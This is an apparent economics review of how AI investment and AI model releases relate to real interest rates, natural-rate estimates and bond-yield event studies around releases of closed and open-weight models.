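The size of the effect depends on whether computers replace workers or need them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, companies can fairly easily use computers in place of workers. Below 1, they need more workers to make use of more computers. Melina and Villa estimate an elasticity of 1.51 from US data for 1980 to mid-2024, with a plausible range of 0.94 to 2.07. Because AI could change this, they also try 0.5 and 3, with computing investment rising from a little over 4% of GDP in 2024 to either 4.3% or 5% by 2029:

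| Elasticity | Change in natural rate if investment reaches 4.3% of GDP | Change if it reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (computers need workers) | +0.37 points | +0.73 points |
| 1.51 (estimated from past data) | +0.01 points | +0.02 points |
| 3 (computers replace workers) | −0.02 points | −0.03 points |

These are five-year averages. Only the first row shows a noticeable effect, and it overstates how much the elasticity matters. When computers need workers, companies are slower to buy them, so Melina and Villa must assume a much larger improvement in technology to reach the same level of investment. When they assume the same improvement in every case, an elasticity of 0.5 mainly removes the initial dip, and the later rise is smaller than with the estimated elasticity.

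The forecasts that Wachter and Wachter use show investment by five technology companies rising by about 1.2% of GDP in 2026 alone. That is more than the five-year increase in Melina and Villa's ambitious scenario, although some of the money goes to buildings and to other countries. Melina and Villa's model also has no foreign lenders and leaves out any direct boost from AI to overall productivity. It is better evidence that the first effect on rates could be small or negative than for any particular estimate of its size.

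### Models that take saving for granted

Models of very rapid AI growth usually treat saving as much less of an obstacle. In GATE, a model the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, a single forward-looking decision-maker divides the world's output between consumption and investment. If the expected return on AI is large enough, this decision-maker consumes less and invests more. Rapid expansion has costs in the model, but nobody has to persuade millions of savers to lend or compete with governments for their money. The high interest rate that real savers might want is only implicit in the choice to consume less.

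*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, examines how quickly robots could build more robots. It relies mainly on production times and costs and doesn't model a market for savings. That is a sensible way to find out what is physically possible, but someone still has to pay for the robots before they bring in any revenue.

For example, suppose the world's robots are worth 1% of GDP and their number doubles every year. Owners have to buy robots worth 1% of today's GDP in the first year, 2% in the second, 4% in the third and 8% in the fourth. If each dollar of robots earns 50 cents a year after costs, the robots earn 4% of GDP in the fourth year. Even if the owners reinvest all of it, they need another 4% of GDP from other people's savings. If each one-point rise in real rates makes another 3% of GDP available, rates would have to rise by 1.3 points. In the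 fifth year, the owners would need 8% of GDP from others, and rates would have to be 2.7 points higher than without the robots.

If the robots instead earned back their full cost within a year, their owners could pay for each doubling without borrowing. The need for outside savings depends on how quickly the robots pay for themselves compared with how fast their number grows. The shortage of savings is worst in the early years because new robots are expensive and their owners are still learning to use them. If AI later makes the robots cheap and productive enough, the shortage ends, and the early delay matters much less.

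### The dispute among central bankers

Central bankers disagree about whether AI calls for higher or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argues that the demand for capital will raise the natural rate. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a Fed official's version of this argument, in which companies invest heavily to make use of AI while households save less because they expect higher wages. Stephen Miran, who joined the Fed's board in 2025, and Kevin Warsh, who now chairs it, have argued that AI will lower inflation and so allow lower rates.

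Citadel Securities' *Some Macro Thoughts AI Will Displace…The Fed’s View of Neutral* raises two objections to Warsh's case. The productivity gains may not show up soon, while construction is already adding to inflation. If the gains do come, they will raise the return on capital, which tends to raise r*. The economics newsletter The Overshoot similarly concludes from the 1990s that new technology can raise real rates by more than it lowers the compensation investors want for inflation.

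*The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) shows how both sides could be right under different conditions. In its model, productivity grows one percentage point faster than usual for ten years. If people expect this, they spend some of their future income before companies can produce more. The natural rate rises, and the central bank should raise its policy rate by about half a percentage point. If the growth surprises people every year, they don't spend ahead of it and the natural rate doesn't change. Inflation falls because production gets cheaper, so the central bank should cut its rate by about three quarters of a percentage point.

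Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, sees both cases in the 1990s. In the middle of the decade, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan argued against raising rates because he suspected that productivity was growing faster than the data showed. By the end of the decade everyone expected rapid growth, and the Fed raised rates six times in less than a year.

Christopher Waller, another Fed governor, doubted that many people spend future income early, because some stick to their spending habits and others can't borrow. Barlevy and colleagues added strong habits to the model and assumed that a third of households spend whatever they earn, and their main result still held. But their model has no capital, so it leaves out investment in data centers. It shows that expected growth can raise rates even without an investment boom, which would push them up further.

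Today looks more like the late 1990s in one respect, because surveys show that economists, technologists and the public all expect AI to raise productivity growth. It is less clear whether AI has already raised it. Barlevy and colleagues report that output per hour has grown by about 2.5% a year since 2023, up from 1.1% in the 2010s, but Horwich reports that a productivity measure that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines has been trending down since 2024.

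By October 2026, Warsh had also told central banks to treat AI investment as a shock that clearly affects demand before supply, according to 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), which relays a Reuters report from the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. He could still believe that AI will eventually lower inflation, but if demand rises first, the case for cutting rates in the meantime is weaker. The Fed and the European Central Bank had both raised rates in September.

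Other officials in Bangkok also leaned toward higher rates. Martins Kazaks of the European Central Bank called AI investment one of the main reasons capital had become more expensive. Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the South African Reserve Bank, said the natural rate was already higher but that nobody could tell by how much. The Bank of Japan had cited AI-related demand as one reason for a recent rate increase. These statements show what central banks believe and how they are likely to act, which can itself raise short-term rates, but they don't establish how much of the rise in yields AI caused.

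### Higher rates without the growth

Because investors can move money between countries, a boom in one country can raise rates in others that aren't growing any faster. The euro area is especially exposed to this because most AI investment is in the United States, followed by Japan and other parts of Asia. The chip-equipment maker ASML and the engineering company Siemens are among the few European companies that clearly benefit.

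A government can keep its debt steady as a share of GDP more easily when its economy grows faster than the interest rate on the debt. If AI raised both growth and interest rates by one point, the debt would be no harder to manage. If only the interest rate rose, the government would need to raise taxes or cut spending. Silicon Continent calculates that a one-point rise would cost France, whose debt is 113% of GDP, about 1% of GDP a year. It would cost Italy, whose debt is 135% of GDP, 1.3%. These costs would build gradually as governments replaced old bonds with new ones at the higher rate.

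Europe could avoid much of this by adopting AI quickly, even if other countries build it. Silicon Continent doubts it will, because strict employment laws made European companies slow to reorganize around earlier information technology. At the Bangkok meetings, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said France would have to look first to its own budget. European savers who lend to American AI companies would earn more, so higher rates would mainly hurt governments, homebuyers and companies that need to borrow.

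## Whether real rates have followed growth in the past

Bond yields can reveal beliefs about AI only if long-term real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Economists have checked this against data going back two centuries and still disagree. Those who find a clear link use data on long-term bonds from recent decades, while those who find a weak or unstable one mostly use short-term rates, longer histories, or both.

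### Inflation-linked bonds and later growth

Chow and colleagues first compare the real yield on inflation-linked government bonds at the end of each year with the country's GDP growth over the life of the bond. Their data begin in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 years. The same was true over 15 and 20 years, for which they have only American and British yields.

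Chow and colleagues also fit a line through the 10-year data, on which an extra percentage point of yield goes with roughly an extra point of growth. It predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade for the US, where the yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for Britain, where it was −0.2%. On the same line, the US yield of 2.9% in early December 2026 would mean growth of about 4% a year until 2036. Chow and colleagues rightly warn against taking such forecasts seriously.

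The chart has far fewer independent observations than points, because two readings taken a year apart share nine of their ten years of growth. If we count only decades that don't overlap, the four countries supply about ten observations in total, and even these are not fully independent because the countries' economies tend to speed up and slow down together. For 20-year periods, the United States and Britain supply one observation each.

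Real rates also fell for decades before the pandemic. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, list slower productivity growth as one of the reasons, along with aging populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies. If aging pushed rates down while growth slowed for some other reason, rates and growth would still have fallen together.

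### What forecasters expected

A better test uses the growth people expected instead of the growth they got. Consensus Economics regularly asks professional forecasters in 89 countries how fast they expect the economy to grow and prices to rise over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues compare these growth forecasts with 10-year real rates. They measure real rates with inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries. For the larger group, they subtract the forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. In both cases they also subtract an estimate of the government's default risk.

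The table gives the rise in the real rate, in percentage points, that goes with a one-point rise in expected growth. Each cell has two estimates because Chow and colleagues use forecasts of both GDP and consumption.

| What they compare | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.19 and 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 and 0.99 | 0.23 and 0.42 |
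| Changes over two years | 0.41 and 0.44 | 0.28 and 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 and 0.63 | 0.82 and 0.89 |

Every estimate is positive. Chow and colleagues put more trust in the estimates based on changes, because the level of a country's real rate is hard to measure precisely. Those twelve estimates average 0.53, so an extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate about half a point higher. In the Ramsey rule, this number is the aversion to uneven consumption, which they had set at 1.

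Real rates have followed expected growth only loosely. Changes in expected growth account for just 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, and Chow and colleagues accept that many other factors must also affect real rates.

They suggest that the estimates in levels are smaller for ordinary bonds because inflation and default risk are hard to measure, especially in emerging markets. That explanation is incomplete, because errors in the measured rate would loosen the fit but would shrink the estimate only if they were related to expected growth. The link between real rates and expected growth may also be weaker in emerging markets, which make up more of the larger sample.

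None of this shows that expected growth causes rates to rise. Chow and colleagues planned a third test to check that, using news of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth without affecting interest rates in any other way. In the November 2023 version of their paper, they write that such news raises both growth and real rates, but they give no estimates and mark the test as still in progress. Andrews and Farboodi describe correlations with expected and actual growth in their summary of the June 2026 version, but don't mention a patent result.

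### Studies that find no stable link

Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, look at short-term rates over a much longer period. To estimate the real rate, they subtract a statistical forecast of inflation from the rate set by the central bank, or the nearest equivalent. They then average the real rate and GDP growth over whole business cycles or over ten years, so that individual recessions matter less.

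A correlation of 1 would mean that growth and real rates always rise and fall together, and −1 that they always move in opposite directions. In all four of their main US comparisons, the sign flips when they leave out a few observations:

| US data | Correlation | What they leave out | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 business cycles, quarterly data | −0.40 | The cycle ending in 1981 | +0.32 |
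| 29 business cycles, annual data | +0.23 | The cycles ending in 1920 and 1948 | −0.23 |
| Ten-year averages, quarterly data | +0.39 | The years after 2007 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year averages, annual data | −0.25 | 1930 to 1950 | +0.31 |

Comparisons between rich countries are a little more favorable to the theory. Hamilton and colleagues found that countries that grew faster had higher real rates on average, in samples starting in 1971, 1984, 1994 and 2004. But without Australia, the correlation since 1984 is negative.

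Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the link between real rates and growth is weak and that other influences, such as financial regulation, inflation trends and bubbles, have mattered more. They don't rule the link out. Someone who trusts the theory could argue for dropping the Depression and World War II, which leaves a modest positive correlation. But they note that they picked these outliers after looking at the charts, so a reader with no prior belief in the theory could just as reasonably see no link.

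Andrews and Farboodi cite four other papers that find a modest or negative relationship between real rates and growth: Hansen and Seshadri (2013), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019), and Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024). The last covers long-term rates from 1311 to 2022.

Published estimates of the natural rate can't settle whether it has followed growth, because some are based on the assumption that it does. The best-known method, which Thomas Laubach and John Williams published in 2003, makes trend growth the main determinant of the natural rate. When John Taylor proposed his rule for setting interest rates in 1993, he chose a real rate of 2% partly because the economy had been growing at 2.2%.

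### Short rates, long rates and expected inflation

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of interest rate. Short-term rates can hide the link between real rates and growth, because growth slows for a year or two after a central bank raises them. Averaging over a business cycle should remove most of this effect, but it doesn't always. The cycle that ended in 1981 lasted just over a year, while the Federal Reserve was keeping rates very high to stop inflation. That one cycle makes Hamilton and colleagues' first correlation negative.

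Short-term and long-term real rates can also differ widely for years. In the cycle from 2001 to 2007, the short-term real rate averaged 0.45%, while long-term TIPS yielded well over 2% at both the start and end of the cycle. A study of short rates could easily reach a different result from a study of long rates.

The second difference is how economists estimate expected inflation. Many assume that people forecast inflation from its recent past. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, and a simple rule based on that assumption would have projected about the same for the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The real rate on a one-year loan at 5% would be 1.3% using the simple rule and 2.3% using the professional forecast. Chow and colleagues criticize Lunsford and West, among others, for estimating expected inflation from past inflation.

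The difficulty of estimating expected inflation is less of a problem for Hamilton and colleagues, who let their forecasting rule change over time. For the postwar United States, their quarterly forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 with the inflation that followed. Predicting inflation one quarter ahead is much easier than predicting it over the life of a 10-year bond, so the problem is worse in studies of long-term rates. Studies that go back centuries also have to account for default risk. In Schmelzing's historical series, real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect this was because lenders feared they wouldn't be repaid.

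There are good reasons, then, to give more weight to inflation-linked bonds. But Chow and colleagues also assume that monetary policy stops affecting real rates over long periods, and *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (Nagel, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. In Nagel's model, people who have lived through high inflation expect more of it, and the central bank keeps real rates high in response. Because people don't expect this to reverse, long-term real rates rise about as much as short-term ones. Memories of inflation could then keep long-term rates high or low for decades, whatever people expect of growth. If Nagel is right, some of the long fall in real yields was not caused by slower growth, and using long-term rates instead of short-term ones doesn't remove the influence of central banks.

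### Real yields in the late 1990s boom

The late 1990s are the closest recent parallel to the AI boom. Companies were investing heavily in a new technology, and US growth reached about 4%, as Halperin recalls in his Mercatus Center interview. Real yields were high by the end of the boom. Long-term TIPS yields averaged 3.96% in 2000, fell by half a point the next year as the boom ended, and by 2007 were 1.6 points below their 2000 average. We would expect this pattern if the boom had raised real rates. The government was also running budget surpluses, which should have held rates down.

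The boom's contribution is harder to estimate. The Treasury first issued TIPS in 1997, when the boom was already under way, so their yields don't cover the whole rise. TIPS were also new and less easily traded, so investors probably wanted some extra yield to hold them. The Fed's rate increases may have pushed yields up too. If investors had come to expect growth of 4% instead of 2.5%, Chow and colleagues' average estimate would put the effect at about 0.8 percentage points, or half of the fall in yields between 2000 and 2007. Saving from emerging economies could explain some of the rest.

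High real yields in 2000 were a poor forecast of later growth. Chow and colleagues fit a line to later data, and it predicts growth of about 5% a year over the following decade for a yield of almost 4%. According to Hamilton and colleagues, growth averaged 2.5% from 2001 to the end of 2007, and then the financial crisis hit. Investors may have expected too much of the internet, or yields may have been high for other reasons. Either way, a high real yield during a technology boom doesn't mean that high growth will follow.

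Earlier booms are harder to study because there were no inflation-linked bonds. For Britain's railway boom in the 1840s, the nominal rate is a better guide to the real rate than it would be today. Hamilton and colleagues find that in most countries in the 19th century, inflation in one year did little to predict inflation in the next. People therefore had little reason to expect inflation to continue, and a change in the nominal rate was usually a change in the real rate too. But their British series is the Bank of England's short-term rate, which is weak evidence about what investors expected over several decades.

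### From growth of a few percent to 30%

If an extra point of expected growth adds 0.53 points to the real rate, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points, roughly half of the 28 the Ramsey rule gives with an aversion of 1. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, 0.19, the real rate would rise by more than 5 points, which is more than the US 10-year real yield has risen since 2021. On these estimates, Chow and colleagues are right that an effect this large would outweigh everything else that moves rates.

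But these numbers come from economies where expected growth changes very little. Chow and colleagues drop any case in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a point between two surveys, to exclude extreme observations. They say the results are mostly similar with those cases included. A jump in expected growth to 30% would be 56 times the largest change they keep. Nobody knows whether the relationship would hold for a change that large, and the arguments about new products and unequal gains are reasons to think it might not.

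The survey estimates are also hard to apply when investors think explosive growth is possible but not certain. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% in year 10. Average expected growth over thirty years then rises by about 1.9 points, and at 0.53 points of yield per point of growth, the 30-year yield should rise by about one point. In the earlier bond-price example, the same belief added only about a third of a point, because most of a bond's price comes from the outcomes in which AI doesn't arrive. This difference barely matters when forecasters are choosing between growth of 2% and 2.5%, but it is large enough for AI that anyone who used the survey estimates to infer a probability from a yield would greatly underestimate the chance of explosive growth.

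### Saving by people who expect to die sooner

There is no past extinction in which to examine interest rates, so the argument relies on how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. The studies from Malawi and of Huntington's disease suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite two more. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that Americans who are pessimistic about their chances of survival save less, even after accounting for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and socioeconomic background. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that when deaths in childbirth fell suddenly in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, years of education rose by 3% for each extra year of life expectancy.

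The Sri Lankan case is useful because the change affected a large part of the population. But education can take a whole career to pay off, and unlike a bond, it can't be sold or left to one's children. People's response to their own death could therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to extinction, which would leave no heirs. Halperin qualifies the theory in the same way, saying that people who expect to die have no reason to save if they don't want to leave anything behind. Someone who saves mainly for her children might barely react to a bad diagnosis but stop saving if she thought everyone was going to die.

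The Cold War is the only case here of a danger that threatened everyone at once, and the evidence from it is conflicting. In their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that people who feared nuclear war saved less. In their 2023 paper, they write that Americans who saw a higher risk saved more, citing a 1990 survey of 431 people and comparisons over time. This may be a slip, because they also report that among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, those with more fear of nuclear war tended to save less. Even a consistent result would be hard to apply to AI, because many people expected to survive a nuclear war and would have needed their savings afterwards.

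## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

None of the past data covers a technology that might raise growth to 30%, so some economists have looked more directly for AI's effect on bond yields. They use event studies, which measure how prices move around a piece of news. If a new AI model changes how much wealth investors expect to have in 2040, or whether they expect to be alive, long-term yields should move around its release. The move around a single release is weak evidence, because inflation reports and Fed meetings move yields too. Over many releases, though, unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down, so its effects should largely cancel out.

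Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to 30 release dates and found that long-term yields tend to fall. The Ramsey rule predicts that good news about AI will raise yields, because investors who expect faster growth, or extinction, have less reason to save. In *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an MIT Sloan article about the 2025 version of the paper, Andrews says he thought that if he found anything, it might be rising growth expectations. The article mistakenly says that bond prices, rather than yields, fell.

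### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi chose to study OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI because these companies most consistently had models near the top of the rankings on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. The sample covers major updates to the companies' main models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It includes 31 releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. More than half of the dates are in 2025.

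The study followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. On average, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

A simple average can mislead when releases come close together. August 6, 2025, for example, was the day after Claude Opus 4.1 came out and the day before GPT-5 did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimate a typical yield change for each day of the window, such as the day before a release or the tenth day after it. When a date belongs to several windows, they assume that the releases' effects add up. This works properly only if every release has the same effect. They acknowledge that this is unlikely, but think the method is better than ignoring the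 overlap.

### Testing whether the fall was chance

To find out how often chance alone would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi repeated their calculation on 5,000 lists of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each year as the real list. For the 10-year Treasury yield and the six-week windows, only about 100 of the random lists gave a fall as large as the real one. That is 2%, which they doubled to 4% because they would have been just as interested in an equally large rise. The result is called a p-value, and a small one means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Economists often use 5% as the cutoff.

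This is a permutation test, and it assumes that companies choose their release dates independently of each other. But a company might rush out a model because a competitor has just released one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the real release dates and slides the whole history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This preserves the clustering of releases but matches each one with yields from the wrong time. If the fall in yields around the real dates isn't unusual compared with the changes in the shifted histories, it could easily be chance. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out releases after July 7, 2025, and uses only 22 dates.

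They also correct for having tested many bonds at once, which gives chance more opportunities to produce an impressive result.

### Good news and bad news about AI progress

Andrews and Farboodi sorted model releases into good and bad news about AI progress using a Metaculus question, which asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the one 15 days after. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases, which they count as good news, and later around 13, which they count as bad news.

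| Releases | Test | p-value, 15 trading days each side | p-value, 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All (22 dates) | Time shift | 8% | 15% |
| Good news | Random dates | 0.7% | 4% |
| Good news | Time shift | 3% | 12% |
| Bad news | Random dates | 98% | 74% |
| Bad news | Time shift | 100% | 100% |

Yields fell around good news and did not rise around bad news. The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter windows, but only one of the six tests for the longer windows remains significant at the 5% level after the correction. We can therefore be more confident that yields fell around the releases than that they stayed lower for six weeks.

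A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test is to rank the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and check whether the rankings agree. For the 10-year TIPS yield, the rank correlation is 0.61 in the shorter windows, so yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved closer by more. In the longer windows the correlation is 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

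This split rules out the simplest explanation for the falling yields that fits the Ramsey rule, which is that the new models disappointed investors and led them to lower their growth forecasts. In that case, yields should have fallen around bad news.

Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether a few unusual events could explain the result, such as the release of GPT-4 and Claude four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any one date changes little. Leaving out two or three never reverses the fall in yields around good news, but some combinations make it statistically insignificant. The fall also holds at longer maturities when they control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, or when they draw the random dates only from days with Fed meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

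The paper found that bond yields fell around good-news releases in each of three periods: up to the end of 2023, during 2024, and during 2025. The 2025 releases are partly a fresh test, because the 2025 version of the paper concentrated on releases from 2023 and 2024. But only nine releases in that last period were good news, so the estimate for it is imprecise.

### Closed and open models

Nearly all of the models in these samples are closed, meaning the companies keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones released from late 2022 to August 2025. From 15 trading days before release to 15 after, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points for the median closed model and rose by about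 10 for the median open one. Across all 47 models, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

He also estimated average effects with a method that allows for overlapping windows, and found larger moves:

| Yield | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year Treasury | −9.8 basis points | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 10-year Treasury | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |
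| 30-year TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

The rise around open models is the less certain half of this result. Its p-value is 7% for the 10-year Treasury yield and 6% for the 30-year, and both are probably a little too low. When Björkegren checked his method on random dates, margins of error that should have been wrong 5% of the time were wrong 8% or 9% of the time. In some of his other tests, the rise is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The evidence for a difference between open and closed models is stronger.

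The two groups also overlap in time. OpenAI released its open-weight model on August 5, 2025, and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Their windows share 29 of 31 trading days, so the data provide very little evidence on whether those two releases had opposite effects.

The results also depend on which open models a researcher includes. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, yields still fell around good news, though less significantly. Björkegren's open group also contains models from Alibaba and Mistral and smaller open models from Google.

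Björkegren finds no meaningful difference in yield changes between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. His comparison mixes open and closed models, whose effects could cancel out, so the apparent conflict with Andrews and Farboodi may not be real. Among closed models alone, he finds that yields fell more when the forecast moved closer, though the estimate is extremely imprecise. Whether a model was open or closed explained the yield changes better than its quality, its distance behind the best model available or, for open models, whether a Chinese company had made it.

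### Early moves and overlapping windows

Much of the fall in yields happens before anyone outside the companies can use the new model. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Björkegren estimates that the 10-year yield falls by 19.5 basis points in total around closed-model releases, with 12.5 of those lost by the day before release.

Leaks could explain some of the fall in yields before a release. The testing organization METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket began to anticipate GPT-5 four days ahead. But most of these examples are from the last week before a release, while yields start to fall two or three weeks ahead. Either investors learn about new models earlier than these cases suggest,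 or something unrelated to AI was lowering yields.

Investors can also react late. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but the sharp fall in Nvidia's shares that commentators blamed on it came a week later. Wider windows can capture late reactions, but they also include more unrelated news. If unrelated news moves the 10-year yield by 6 basis points on a typical day, it would typically move the yield by about 46 basis points over 60 trading days. Averaging over 30 separate windows would reduce this noise to about 8.5 basis points, so an average fall of 10 would still be hard to distinguish from noise.

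Three-day windows contain much less noise, about 10 basis points for one release and 2.5 for the average of 17. Kung, Lustig and Paron report that the 10-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days around 17 releases, and by 9 over fifteen days. Christensen and Rudebusch also find that yields fall in three-day windows. These results make it less likely that unrelated news alone explains the fall in the wide windows, but the studies use many of the same releases, so their results aren't independent.

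The 30 releases also provide less information than 30 separate experiments would, because their windows overlap. Three releases came within a week in November 2025. With sixteen releases that year and windows of 61 trading days, an average day in 2025 belonged to almost four windows, which left few days outside any window for comparison. The permutation and time-shift tests account for this overlap in their p-values, but they can't recover the missing information.

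The release dates are partly a matter of judgment. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to January 30, 2025, while Björkegren uses December 11, 2024, as do Christensen and Rudebusch. If the December date is right, even the six-week window around January 30 starts after the model was released. One wrong date wouldn't overturn the result, but such errors matter more in a sample of 30 than in a sample of 300.

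### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the Ramsey rule to work out what investors would have to believe. They assume that AI's effect on long-run growth begins after ten years, so they look at the interest rates that TIPS prices imply for years 11 to 20. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points more than over other periods of the same length. Under the Ramsey rule with an aversion of 2, this could mean that investors expect annual consumption growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, that they think the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) is 0.098 percentage points lower, or some mixture of the two.

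Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered the rate for year 20 more than the rate for year 11. Andrews and Farboodi find that rates fell by about the same amount across these years, so they think uncertainty played little part.

They can also test whether the chance of an extreme outcome explains the whole move in yields. An ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. If investors came to think extinction less likely, both prices should rise by the same percentage. But ordinary bonds rose more than TIPS at maturities of nine years or longer. Something else must have contributed, most likely lower expected inflation.

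The implied changes in belief are small for one release but implausibly large for all 30. Together, the releases would have lowered expected growth by 1.47 percentage points or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. In the first case, investors who had expected 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%. In the second, the chance must have started at 2.93% or higher, which under the Ramsey rule would have kept real yields near or above 3%. They were 1.6% at the end of 2022.

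Investors might have changed their minds back between releases, in which case the 30 changes wouldn't add up in this way. Andrews and Farboodi also call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. The estimates depend heavily on the sample and method. In their 2025 version, which used 15 releases, the estimated yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.208 points, about twice the later figure.

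A lower term premium could explain part of the fall even if these beliefs did not change. Using a model developed by Federal Reserve staff, PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to lower term premiums. If that share also applied to Andrews and Farboodi's estimates, the average release would have lowered expected growth by only about 0.025 points. But another model might give a different split, and PIMCO has a possible conflict of interest because it sells bond funds.

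PIMCO also looked at the real rate that bond prices imply for the five years starting five years from now. From January 2023 this rate rose by about 100 basis points, but it fell by a total of about 100 on the 43 days when major models came out, so it must have risen by about 200 on the other days. PIMCO doesn't report testing whether this could be chance. If the rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, its total move over 43 random days would typically be about 39 up or down, so a fall of 100 would be unusual.

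### Why good news might lower yields

In the models discussed earlier, good news about AI could lower safe rates for any of three reasons: workers save more because they fear for their wages, rich owners save much of their gains, or faster growth makes government debt safer. Extra borrowing to build data centers should raise yields, so it can't explain the fall.

Share prices are consistent with all three reasons. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares tend to move with AI stocks with those whose shares don't. In three-day windows around 29 releases by leading AI developers, the first group outperformed the second by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points around 36 releases by other developers. Investors therefore seem to have treated the leading models as good news for AI companies. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement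 in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares, but they used much longer windows, in which a gain of 1% would be hard to detect.

The evidence that investors came to see US government debt as safer is mixed. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that term premiums and break-even inflation both fell around releases, as their explanation predicts. But if they were right, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi find no consistent change in the price of five-year contracts. The premium companies pay over the government's borrowing rate should also have risen around good news, and it didn't. This second test is weaker, because good news about AI might make some companies safer too. Break-even inflation also fell more consistently around bad news than around good news, which doesn't fit Kung, Lustig and Paron's explanation well.

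None of the three reasons explains why yields didn't rise around bad news. If good news makes workers fear for their jobs, for example, bad news should reassure them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been bad overall. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases, but it also rose by 0.5 points around the bad-news ones. A release could lead forecasters to expect one particular set of abilities later while making them more confident that advanced AI would arrive.

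If so, yields should have fallen a little around the bad-news releases as well. Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds did fall slightly, though not significantly, while TIPS yields hardly moved. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 changed around only 12 of the 30 releases, mostly in 2022 and 2023. By late 2023 it was already above 95%, so later releases could hardly raise it.

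Björkegren's results favor the explanation based on unequal gains. A closed model lets its owner keep more of the profit, while an open one lets other companies use AI more cheaply. Björkegren cites research that finds open models cost 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. If investors expect closed models to concentrate wealth and open ones to spread it, yields could fall when closed models are released and rise when open ones are. Open models might also raise yields by leading more companies to borrow and invest in their own computers. The explanation based on safer government debt fits less well, because both kinds of model should raise productivity and tax revenue. But this comparison relies on the rise in yields around open models, which is among the least certain of these findings.

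## What pushed real yields up in 2026

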